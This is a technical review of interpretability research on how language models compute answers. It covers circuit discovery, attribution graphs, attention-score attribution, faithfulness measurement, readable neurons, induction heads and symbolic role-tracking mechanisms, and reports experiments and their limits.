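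A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but patching often makes large ones, and the resulting error is particularly bad when attention is sharp. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, and the correct one scores 4.6 higher, giving it a weight of 0.99. The gradient there is only about 0.01 per unit of score. If the altered prompt reverses the lead, a change of 9.2, the gradient estimate is a fall of about 0.09, but the weight actually falls by 0.98. The estimate can therefore miss an edge because the head's attention is so sharp. A widely used variant, EAP-IG, reduces this problem by averaging gradients at several points between the two inputs.

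### Attribution graphs

Patching can show that a head or an MLP matters without revealing what information it handles. These components are also large, and each may do many unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a model's computation on one prompt as a graph of features.

Ameisen and colleagues obtain the features by training a transcoder to substitute for the MLPs. A transcoder approximates an MLP using a wider layer in which few units are active at a time (*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024). In their version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about a hundred are active at each token position.

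In an 18-layer test model, the substitute reproduced the original's most likely next token on only 50% of prompts, in a test that excluded the easiest predictions. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an error term for each prompt they study to make up the difference. They also freeze each head's attention pattern and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. With these changes, the substitute reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt.

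Once these values are frozen, the direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is a(s) w(s, t), where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s, t) is the combined strength of the direct routes from s to t. This product is the value of the edge between them, and the target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads through features that promote the first letter of its word, and the paths meet at features that promote "DAG".

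Such graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. Pruning usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. The pruned graph is much easier to read, but part of its sparsity comes from how the features were trained and how much the researchers chose to prune.

The error terms guarantee the right output, so matching it is no evidence that the graph is correct. Ameisen and colleagues checked whether changing features had the effects that the graphs predicted. The predicted influence of one feature on another correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. When they made the same change in the original and replacement models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. They treat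 the graphs as hypotheses and test important links in the original model.

A more basic drawback of freezing attention is that a graph can show that a head moved information from one token to another, but not why it attended there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where option B is 1945. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter "B" in the list of options but doesn't show how the model picked that option. They call their graphs "essentially useless" in such cases.

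### Why a head looks where it does

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. This works because queries and keys are both linear functions of the residual stream. Suppose the stream at the querying position contains features with activities a(m) and directions f(m), and the stream at the other position contains features with activities b(n) and directions g(n). Then

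s(i, j) = Σₘ Σₙ a(m) b(n) [f(m) · W g(n)] + remainder

where W combines the head's query and key matrices, and the remainder contains constants and whatever the features failed to capture. Each term is the contribution of one query feature and one key feature. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to every edge in the graph, which identifies the heads whose scores need explaining.

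In the World War II question, the responsible heads matched query features for answering a multiple-choice question with a "correct answer" feature at the text of option B. Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening the "correct answer" feature on option B and strengthening it on a wrong option. They could not fully trace how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error terms obscured the earlier steps.

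The details of a pathway also matter for claims about reasoning. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to retrieve the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they did not. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the heads' queries changed the answer to "No".

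The same heads helped the model judge whether 18 + 5 = 23. They matched a feature for numbers five apart with the number 5, and there was again no clear sign that the model had first calculated the sum. The reuse of the heads suggests a fairly general way of checking whether things fit. But accepting a correct sum is weak evidence that a model can add, since it may only need to recognize a property of the numbers.

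Query-key attribution explains a position's score, but the position's final weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. To understand why a head gave a position little weight, researchers still have to look for the features that suppressed it.

### A test on 129 questions

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe an attempt to use this method to explain a failure and then reverse it. In the November study, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered all correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

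The model seemed to err because the heads that normally select the answer attended to the wrong places. It had probably not come to treat the wrong option as true, because the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases. A late component was probably not reversing a correct choice either, because the answer-selecting heads were already failing to favour the right option.

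Query-key attribution pointed to a query feature that the researchers named "refuse and redirect", which is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In the answer-selecting heads, it interacted with key features for harmful content and lowered the attention scores. For one such head, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. Suppressing the query feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same result, which is good evidence that it acts through attention.

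The accuracy of 48.1% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options, which fits the finding that both options received similar attention. A model that reliably picked the wrong answer would score near zero, so the result gives little support to the idea that the model was carefully choosing false answers.

The explanation is incomplete, however. Each term in the attention score is a product involving a pair of features, so removing either feature should remove the term's effect. Yet suppressing the harm feature on the correct answer did not reliably restore accuracy. Strengthening it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%, but the researchers had to intervene in more layers. They suggest that information about harm is spread over several features or layers. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

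### Several circuits can fit the same behaviour

Even when an intervention succeeds, several explanations may still fit the results. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each gave perfect accuracy, and each circuit had on average about 536 possible interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

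Larger networks had more explanations. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may differ from such toy networks. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so there are no new inputs that could distinguish the rival explanations.

The problem does occur in language models, though. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that choose the right name in the Mary-and-John task, and penalized each new circuit for reusing edges from an earlier one. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each scored 100% with every other edge set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. Chen and colleagues conclude that many mechanisms for the task operate side by side.

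The results could also mean that the second circuit is not an independent mechanism. If it were, one would expect it to keep working without the first circuit. But when the first circuit was removed and the rest of the model kept, accuracy dropped to 46%, roughly the level of guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. Either the 96 edges shared by the two circuits are important, or the model's other edges interfere with the second circuit once the first is gone. A search that optimizes a set of edges for one task may also assemble a circuit that can do the task in isolation but plays a different role in the intact model.

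Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges may carry out the same computation. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, using tokens that ranged from rare to common. The circuits looked different across frequency ranges, but edges specific to one range also helped with the others. In four of the five models, a core shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal values from runs with rare and common tokens were also interchangeable.

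To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorized table, depending on a cue. The tests did find distinct mechanisms in these models. The distinction matters for general reasoning because copying from the prompt can extend to new material, unlike using a memorized table.

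*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task. In fewer than half of the pairs, a circuit for one variant reproduced the model's behaviour on the other. Some variants of the Mary-and-John task appeared to use different mechanisms. Researchers therefore can't assume that two circuits are equivalent because they were found for the same named task, or that they are different because their edges differ.

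Some of the variation comes from the search itself. When Chen and colleagues changed the order in which ACDC visited the heads within a layer, the resulting circuits had 353 edges on average but only 174 in common. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that importance scores vary from input to input even with exact patching. A search averages these scores and applies a cutoff, so a tiny difference can decide whether an edge is included. Repeating the search and keeping the edges that usually appear gives a more consistent result.

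Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation has to be unique if it lets people predict and control a model's behaviour. Physics also has equivalent formulations of the same theory. For claims about general reasoning, rival explanations matter when they predict different answers on unfamiliar inputs.

### Faithfulness depends on what gets removed

Researchers usually measure a circuit's faithfulness as a percentage, by removing everything outside the circuit and dividing the remaining logit difference by that of the full model. Removing a component means replacing its output with another value, and the choice of value changes what the test measures.

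| Replacement value | What it removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component supplies, including information that never varies | It can put the model into states that don't occur in normal use |
| Average over a set of prompts | Information that varies within the set | The result depends on the set |
| Value from an altered prompt | Information that differs between the two prompts | The result depends on the alteration |

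Miller and colleagues tested how much such choices matter for the best-known circuit for the Mary-and-John task, which Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small. The original score was 87%. Removing individual edges instead of whole components, while keeping to the circuit's token positions, gave a typical score well above 100%. Scores were lower when components were removed at every position, and also when removed values were replaced with values from altered prompts instead of averages.

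Even the order of the arithmetic can change the faithfulness score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives a faithfulness of 100%, because both averages are 2.5. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Neither score shows that the circuit's logit difference is too small on one prompt and too large on the other. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness varies widely between real prompts.

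Two methods of removing an edge can give different circuits without either being wrong. For example, researchers built a small transformer from a known program to calculate what proportion of the preceding characters are "x". One of its edges carries information about position. Setting that edge to zero destroys the information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both prompts, so the edge can be left out. Miller and colleagues conclude that the method of removal helps define the task, and that researchers need to decide whether tracking positions is part of what they want to explain.

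Makou and colleagues point out that many studies identify particular edges but then test a larger circuit, keeping every outgoing edge of any component that sends at least one selected edge. In their experiments, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with testing only the selected edges. Claims about sparse connectivity need to be tested on the selected edges alone, because the larger circuit restores many of the connections that were supposedly left out.

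### Other components compensate

Removing a component can also change what the rest of the model does. According to Chen and colleagues, Wang's team found backup heads in GPT-2 small that contributed little until the team removed the heads that normally supply the name. Later researchers called such compensation the hydra effect.

Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of all attention heads to stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating a name. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, fewer than half as many alterations were enough. Freezing prevents the other heads from attending somewhere new, so it gives a better measure of what the altered heads contribute. The unfrozen test is still the right one for predicting how the model will behave after the change.

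Removing components one at a time can miss their importance. Chen and colleagues identified three edges in GPT-2 that lead from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. With only those edges, the model scored 86.7% on the Mary-and-John task. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Removing one edge already breaks this chain, so the further drop from removing a second must involve other routes that use the same edges. Testing groups of components can reveal such dependencies, but there are too many possible groups to test them all.

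### Heads do more than one task reveals

A pathway's components may seem to have specific roles only because researchers tested a narrow set of prompts. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to examine how an attention head behaves on general text, where the examples where it is most active may have little to do with the task in which it was first noticed.

One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was already known to measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On general text, it also linked the parts of long words and years. For example, the model splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. The head seemed to do this for all years from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested each year, it attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither the attention maps nor the feature pairs had shown this limit.

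By contrast, the examples that most activated the head that selects answers in multiple-choice questions were all other kinds of text, including sentiment labels and dialogue between speakers. The head seemed to find whatever earlier content the model was about to repeat. Different features drove it in each setting, so Luger and colleagues are unsure whether this is one general function or many similar ones, though their best guess is one general function.

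Controlled prompts can still uncover a real pattern. The head that linked "Ivory" to "a" also picked out cities that didn't belong to a named country. In 98% of 185 sentences that each listed four cities from the country and one foreign city, it attended most to the foreign one. The head's matrices showed the same pattern, with a country's query pointing away from the keys of its own cities. But many of the head's examples from general text didn't clearly fit this description. The experiment showed that the head can pick out foreign cities, but this may be only part of its role.

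Researchers can now make such comparisons more easily. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced a public version in June that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Looking at general text helps researchers describe a head, but the limit at 1986 shows that they then need to test the description on inputs chosen to challenge it.

Whole circuits have a similar problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that, in five models, circuits built from heads and MLPs were consistent across examples of a task. But removing an unrelated task's circuit harmed performance on a task about as much as removing the task's own circuit, because the circuits shared most of their MLPs. Circuits built from individual neurons were specific to a task but varied too much between examples to describe the task as a whole.

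### The case for reading neurons directly

Researchers turned to transcoders and similar tools largely because neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, seemed unreadable. Many neurons responded to apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, challenged this view in late 2026.

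*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model in which each token uses only a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each forward pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used these to distinguish passages that strongly activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Some passages written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

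In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that neurons usually grow from one meaning to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which looks unrelated to "iy" unless one knows the intermediate step. Counting positive and negative responses separately, Cammarata estimates from preliminary checks of another Qwen model that about 90% of neuron responses have one main role, 7% have two related roles, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A similar 2023 project at OpenAI, which Cammarata started, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

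If this holds up, researchers could trace pathways through the model's own neurons. They would no longer need error terms that hide earlier steps of a computation, or a substitute model that matches the original on half of the prompts. Two research teams could also compare pathways more easily, since they would start from the same neurons instead of separately trained features.

The evidence is strongest for large activations, and telling a relevant passage from random text is easier than telling it from a closely related one. Cammarata acknowledges that the estimates also depend on what counts as a single role. Both works come from the same company, and Cammarata is an author of both. They make a good case that neurons are far more readable than researchers believed in 2023, but circuits made of readable neurons may still be hard to read.

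The connections between readable units can be misleading too. In the one-layer model studied in Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions". That combination never occurs in the training data, so the connection only makes predictions worse. It exists because many connections share a residual stream with too few dimensions to keep them apart, and clearer units alone don't remove this problem. The researchers could delete the least effective 70% of connections with almost no loss, but they had to measure each connection's effect to find that 70%.

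Readable neurons would not explain attention either. A neuron writes in one direction, whereas an attention head can write in many, and the head's attention scores depend on pairs of features at different positions. Luger and colleagues say that no one yet knows how to divide attention into simple units, as transcoders do for MLPs. Explaining why a head attends to one position and not another would still require methods such as query-key attribution.

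### Checks for a pathway claim

No single score can establish that a sparse pathway explains an answer and that the pathway is general. A convincing claim should pass at least these checks:

- The researchers name the output they want to explain and the values they use for removed parts. They then test exactly the edges they selected and report the worst prompts as well as the average.
- The pathway reproduces the behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled, and damaging the pathway disrupts the behaviour in the full model. Tests on groups of components, with and without frozen attention, check for compensation.
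- Repeated searches lead to the same edges, or to circuits that respond in the same way when researchers exchange their intermediate values.
- Random circuits of the same size perform worse, and damage to the pathway affects the task more than it affects unrelated ones.
- For attention, the explanation covers why the heads select those positions, and changing the proposed query or key features moves the attention as predicted.
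- The description correctly predicts what happens on inputs that played no part in finding the pathway.

Testing for general reasoning requires a stricter version of the last check, in which the new inputs lie outside coverage. In the earlier example of addition followed by multiplication, the pair (3, 4) never appeared in training. Researchers can run the model on (3, 4, 2), copy the intermediate value that should stand for 7, and insert it into a run on (1, 2, 4). If the pathway computes the sum, the answer should change from 12 to 28. A pathway that had only learned which familiar pairs are interchangeable would not be expected to produce the right intermediate value for (3, 4).

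## Copying and abstract variables

Induction heads continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. After "A B … A", they predict B, even when A and B never occurred together in training. This makes them one of the simplest pathways that pattern matching cannot explain. Larger models also seem to have heads that track a token's role, such as "same as the first item", much as a computer program uses variables.

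### How an induction head works

Suppose A is at position 5, B is at position 6, and A occurs again at position 40. In the small attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues studied, predicting position 41 takes two steps:

1. In the first layer, one head attends from every position to the position before it and copies the token there into the residual stream. The stream at position 6 now records that the current token is B and the previous token was A.
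2. In the second layer, the induction head at position 40 forms its query from the current token, A. It forms its keys from the records of previous tokens, so the best match is position 6, not position 5. The value at position 6 carries B, and the head raises B's score.

If A has not occurred before, the head attends to the start marker and does almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights directly. In every induction head, the matching matrices favoured keys that recorded the same token as the query, and the copying matrices raised the score of whichever token the head attended to.

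A single layer has no efficient way to do this, because the key at position 6 would depend only on B and its position, not on the A just before it. Most heads in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model copied tokens, but only to places where training statistics made those tokens plausible.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer model can do the task only if its size grows with the length of the input. If the model has h heads, vectors with m entries and p bits of precision, the product hmp must grow at least in proportion to that length.

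The proof uses a text of k pairs, each a marker followed by an answer of 0 or 1. One marker is a question mark, and the text ends with a second question mark, so the model must output the answer that followed the first. Alice knows all the answers, and Bob knows which marker is the question mark. In a one-layer model, each key and value depends on a single token and its position, so Alice can work out her tokens' share of a head's weighted average and send it to Bob as one vector and one number. Bob adds his own tokens' share to get the model's output.

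Alice doesn't know which answer Bob needs, so her messages for all the heads must together contain all k answers, which takes at least k bits. The total length of these messages is roughly proportional to hmp, so hmp must grow with k. The argument fails for two layers because the second layer's keys can combine Alice's tokens with Bob's. Two layers with one head each are enough, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to heads that match the last several tokens instead of just one.

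In trained models, the first layer matters mainly for what it supplies to the second. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that accuracy on a copying task rose suddenly to 99.99% as induction circuits formed. When the researchers then removed the first-layer heads' direct effect on the output but kept their input to the second layer, accuracy fell by only 0.01 percentage points. Earlier in training, the direct effect had helped, perhaps through the three-token associations that one-layer models store.

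Elhage and colleagues tested induction heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right positions, although statistics about which tokens usually follow each other were useless. An induction head thus generalizes to new combinations of tokens, but its rule is very limited. After "2 + 3 = 5, 4 + 3 =", a head that matches only the last token attends to the earlier equals sign and promotes 5 rather than 7. Some heads match more loosely, for example on a rhyme, but Luger and colleagues found that they copy in the same way.

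### Four ways to learn from a sequence

Induction heads are one mechanism for in-context learning, in which a model adapts to a pattern in the input without changing its trained weights. A model can also adapt by recognizing a pattern it has memorized. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied what determines which mechanism a small transformer uses.

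A two-layer transformer was trained on sequences from K Markov chains and tested on sequences from new ones. In a Markov chain, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities. Depending on K and the length of training, the model's predictions came close to one of four strategies, called algorithmic phases.

| Phase | What it counts | What it predicts from | Main steps in the circuit |
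|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | States | The counts | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and an MLP converts the average into scores |
| 1-Mem | States | A memorized table | Both MLPs use the same average and the current state to retrieve the table |
| 2-Gen | Pairs of neighbouring states | The counts | An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states that followed |
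| 2-Mem | Pairs of neighbouring states | A memorized table | An MLP encodes each pair, the second attention layer averages the codes, and another MLP retrieves the table |

For example, suppose the sequence is "a b a c a b a". Counting single states, as in 1-Gen, gives a frequency of 4/7 for a, 2/7 for b and 1/7 for c. Counting what followed earlier occurrences of a, as in 2-Gen, gives 2/3 for b and 1/3 for c, which predicts the next state much better when order matters in the chain. The memorizing strategies use the counts to identify the training chain and then apply its stored probabilities. They need a shorter sequence to predict well, but they have no stored probabilities for a new chain.

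Gibson and colleagues found these circuits by testing one edge at a time, replacing its value with an average. When they restricted models to slightly adjusted versions of the circuits, the models kept much of their performance.

The 2-Mem circuit computes

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(s(i − 1), s(i))

prediction = ψ(s(n), φ)

where λ is the code for a pair of neighbouring states, φ is the average code and ψ is the final MLP's computation. Gibson and colleagues call φ a task vector because it identifies the chain. When they took φ from a sequence generated by chain B and inserted it into a run on a sequence from chain A, the model predicted according to chain B's table.

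All four circuits are sparse in their edges, so edge sparsity does not separate memorizing from generalizing here. The second layer's attention is focused in 2-Gen and spread out in 2-Mem, but focused attention is only one way to generalize. When Gibson and colleagues forced that layer to attend evenly to every position, which rules out an induction head, the model could still generalize to new chains if it had trained on enough of them and its vectors had room for about 100 numbers, one for each entry in a ten-by-ten table.

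Whether the model memorized or generalized depended on the number of training chains. Below about 94 chains, it memorized them. Between about 94 and 7,000, it first generalized but switched to memorizing if training continued long enough. Above roughly 7,000, the researchers expect it to keep generalizing indefinitely. They extrapolated that threshold from how the switch slowed as the number of chains grew.

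The lower threshold seems to depend on whether the induction head or the memorizing circuit develops faster. With 94 chains, some training runs formed an induction head fairly early and others never did, although they differed only in their random starting point. Slowing the induction head's development roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the model which chain it was reading, which made memorizing easier, raised the threshold tenfold. The upper threshold seems to reflect how many tables the model can store and retrieve. Both thresholds are specific to this small model. Between them, the model learned a general procedure and later replaced it with a memorized one that predicted its training data better, which larger models might also do.

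Gibson and colleagues also add to Zucchet and colleagues' explanation of why sparse attention appears abruptly. The induction head's two layers are almost useless without each other, yet training reliably produces both. One reason is that a state in these chains is slightly more likely than usual to recur two steps later, so attending to the previous state helps a little even before the second layer works. When Gibson and colleagues removed this correlation, the first layer's attention to the previous state grew more slowly at first, with the square of training time instead of linearly.

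### From tokens to roles

An induction head relies on an earlier occurrence of the current token. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies a task where induction heads do not help. Each prompt contains two complete examples of a rule and the start of a third, such as "lamp river lamp, chair moon chair, salt door". The rule here is ABA, so the answer is "salt". Under the other rule, ABB, it would be "door". Yang and colleagues drew the tokens at random from the vocabulary, and no two examples share a token. Llama3-70B answered 95% of such prompts correctly.

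They propose that the model solves the task in three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads attend from the third word of each example to its earlier copy. They pass on the position of that copy within the example, in this case "first", and little about the word itself.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to the third word of each complete example. They collect the label "first" as a prediction of the role that comes next.
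3. In later layers, retrieval heads use the label to find the first word of the unfinished example and copy "salt".

The labels act as variables because the same label can stand for "lamp", "chair" or "salt". A retrieval head looks up the variable's current value, as a program does when it follows a pointer to a location in memory.

Yang and colleagues tested whether a head carries a role or a word by patching its output between prompts designed to separate the two. The words below are illustrative.

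| | Prompt | Rule | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | lamp river lamp, chair moon chair, salt door | ABA | salt |
| Roles changed | river lamp lamp, moon chair chair, door salt | ABB | salt |
| Words swapped | lamp river lamp, chair moon chair, door salt | ABA | door |

The first two prompts have the same third word in every example and the same answer, so copying information about the answer word from the second prompt into the first should change nothing. Copying information about its role should make the model apply ABB to "salt door" and answer "door". The third prompt has the original rule but a different answer, so a head whose output changes "salt" to "door" must carry information about the word.

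The results matched the proposed stages. Role information had its largest effects at the third words in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. Word information had its largest effects at the end of the prompt in later layers. At each stage, relatively few heads had large effects. These heads mostly attended where the hypothesis predicted, and their attention was more focused in the second example than in the first.

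Yang and colleagues also removed heads of each of the three types, starting with those that had the largest effects, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead started with the heads in the same layers that had the smallest effects, they had to remove nearly all of the model's heads to lower the probability as much. The heads with the largest effects are therefore necessary for this task, though the experiment does not show whether they are specific to it.

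Symbolic induction heads are mostly different from ordinary induction heads, since scores for the two types correlated at only 0.13. Symbolic induction heads largely overlap with the heads that produce function vectors, which are compact representations of the task shown in a prompt (a correlation of 0.82). Yang and colleagues measured these scores on ABA and ABB prompts, so the results don't establish whether the same heads handle other tasks.

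The variables are also not fully abstract. Yang and colleagues compared the outputs of the first two types of head across prompts and found that role explained most of the similarity, but the outputs still carried some trace of the specific tokens. They suggest that these traces could help explain why language models reason better about some contents than others. If so, the same pathway would be partly abstract and partly sensitive to content, which fits the mixed human and model performance that Studdiford and Lupyan found.

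Other models also seem to represent rules separately from words. In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which share a rule but no words. They trained a simple classifier on one set of words to recognize the rule from what each layer adds to the residual stream, then tested it on the other set. The classifier worked best in the middle layers, where the specific token was also harder to recover. They report the same general pattern in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

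A classifier can detect information that the model never uses, so Zhang and colleagues also removed attention heads. They ranked the heads by how strongly their activity combined information with that of other heads while the model solved school maths problems. Accuracy fell most when they removed the highest-ranked heads, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they removed the lowest-ranked heads. This shows that the highest-ranked heads matter for maths problems, but not that they matter because they represent rules like ABBA. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified the algorithm these components carry out.

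### Why abstract roles develop

Llama's training data are too large and varied to reveal why it developed these mechanisms. Li and Webb (2026) therefore trained models from scratch on a similar task with one complete example (*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*). A typical input has five tokens, such as "lamp river lamp salt door", and the model predicts the sixth. Their main model used the GPT-2 small architecture.

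This model developed three symbol abstraction heads but none of the symbolic induction or retrieval heads found in Llama. It stored the two candidate answers in separate parts of the residual stream at the last position. Later layers then rotated these parts according to the rule, which moved the right token to where it could determine the output. Two models can therefore infer a rule with similar heads but apply it differently.

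To measure whether a model relies on an abstract role, Li and Webb changed the role while leaving every token as it was. They averaged the residual stream at the third token over many ABA prompts and did the same for ABB prompts. For an ABA prompt with stream z, they substituted

z′ = z − average(ABA) + average(ABB)

at every layer. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model then gives exactly the answer required by the other rule.

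| What varied in training | Less diverse or more predictable data | Flip rate | More diverse or less predictable data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of distinct examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Vocabulary size | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 tokens or more | Close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens with a fixed role | 100% | Near 0% | 0% | 98% |

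The first row is the least surprising, because models trained on few examples also failed on new prompts. The last row is more revealing because it shows a shortcut that ordinary test accuracy could not distinguish from the abstract rule. Every token had a fixed role, with some appearing only as A and others only as B, so the model could infer the rule from the third token's identity without comparing it with anything. Accuracy was near its maximum on new prompts with the usual token roles, but the flip rate was close to zero.

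Reversing the roles at test time could show whether a model compares tokens or has learned each token's role separately. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models trained on fixed roles failed when A tokens appeared as B and B tokens as A. Models with larger vocabularies passed, even when every token had a fixed role in training. A large vocabulary makes it harder to learn each token's role separately, so comparing tokens becomes the easier solution.

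Vocabulary size also determines how much substitution between familiar fragments could achieve. With 50 tokens, there are about 11 million possible prompts, and Li and Webb's 2 million training prompts included 18% of them, which gives a learner many chances to learn which fragments are interchangeable. With 10,000 tokens, there are about 200 million possible three-token examples, and 2 million prompts can contain at most 1% of them. Almost every test prompt then opens with a triple that was not in the training data. Like the learner that had never seen the pair (3, 4), the model has no coverage of these triples, yet it still answers correctly. This is good evidence that it generalizes outside coverage, probably by using whether two tokens are the same, a property that applies to all tokens.

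Models with small vocabularies could eventually reach the abstract solution. With 50 tokens, the main model's flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps as it needed to reach high accuracy. A much smaller two-layer model took longer to solve the task, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut. Gibson and colleagues observed the opposite change, in which further training replaced a general solution with a memorized one, so longer training alone favours neither kind of solution.

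### The same behaviour without attention

Li and Webb next removed parts of the transformer that seemed useful for handling variables. They gave each position its own MLP weights, made queries, keys and values identical, or replaced the dot product in attention with a small learned network. The first two models still had flip rates of 100%, and the third averaged about 90%.

They then removed attention. A plain MLP that received all the token vectors joined into one long input also reached a flip rate of 100% in all five training runs. It responded to fixed token roles much as the transformer did, but needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its highest accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Attention made learning faster but was not necessary for an abstract rule to control the answer.

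This weakens one argument for sparse attention pathways. Yang and colleagues' experiments show that particular heads carry out the task in Llama. They don't show that attention makes the solution abstract, because diverse data led a network without attention heads to a solution that passed the same tests. The pathway in Llama could be symbolic and causally important even if its abstractness comes from the training data.

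The comparison is limited because nobody yet knows how the MLP computes its answer. The MLP has no separate stream for each position, so Li and Webb had to add the role change to its entire internal vector. A successful flip shows that some direction in this vector represents the rule regardless of the tokens, which is a weaker finding than a step-by-step trace of the computation.

The MLP also has a fixed number of input slots, with separate weights for each. If it learns to compare the first and third slots, it won't necessarily apply the same comparison to the eleventh and thirteenth. An attention head uses the same matrices at every position, so it can accept longer inputs, though its accuracy may decline. Li and Webb tested models on inputs of the same length as in training, so their results cover new contents and combinations but not new lengths, where attention could still matter.

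The task is very simple, though it is a reasonable test of abstraction because psychologists have used similar sequences to study whether people represent abstract rules. Choosing between ABA and ABB only requires checking whether the third token matches the first or the second, so the "symbol" that Li and Webb exchange could be a switch with two settings. Their ten longer rules are more demanding and include patterns with three different tokens, but the model still only has to recognize a familiar rule and apply it once. Neither study tests whether a model can invent a rule, combine two rules, or use the result of one step in the next. The studies do establish that networks can compute with roles that are largely independent of content, which is one component of general reasoning.

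### Keeping track of what belongs together

Most reasoning also requires binding, or keeping track of which items belong together. After reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model has to link Ann to pie. Earlier researchers had found that models can give both members of a pair the same internal label, which Li and Webb call a binding ID. Li and Webb's models developed such labels on a task with two pairs, and the results again depended on the data. Swapping the labels flipped 100% of answers when tokens had no fixed roles and 44% when all tokens did. A plain MLP reached 100% on this task as well.

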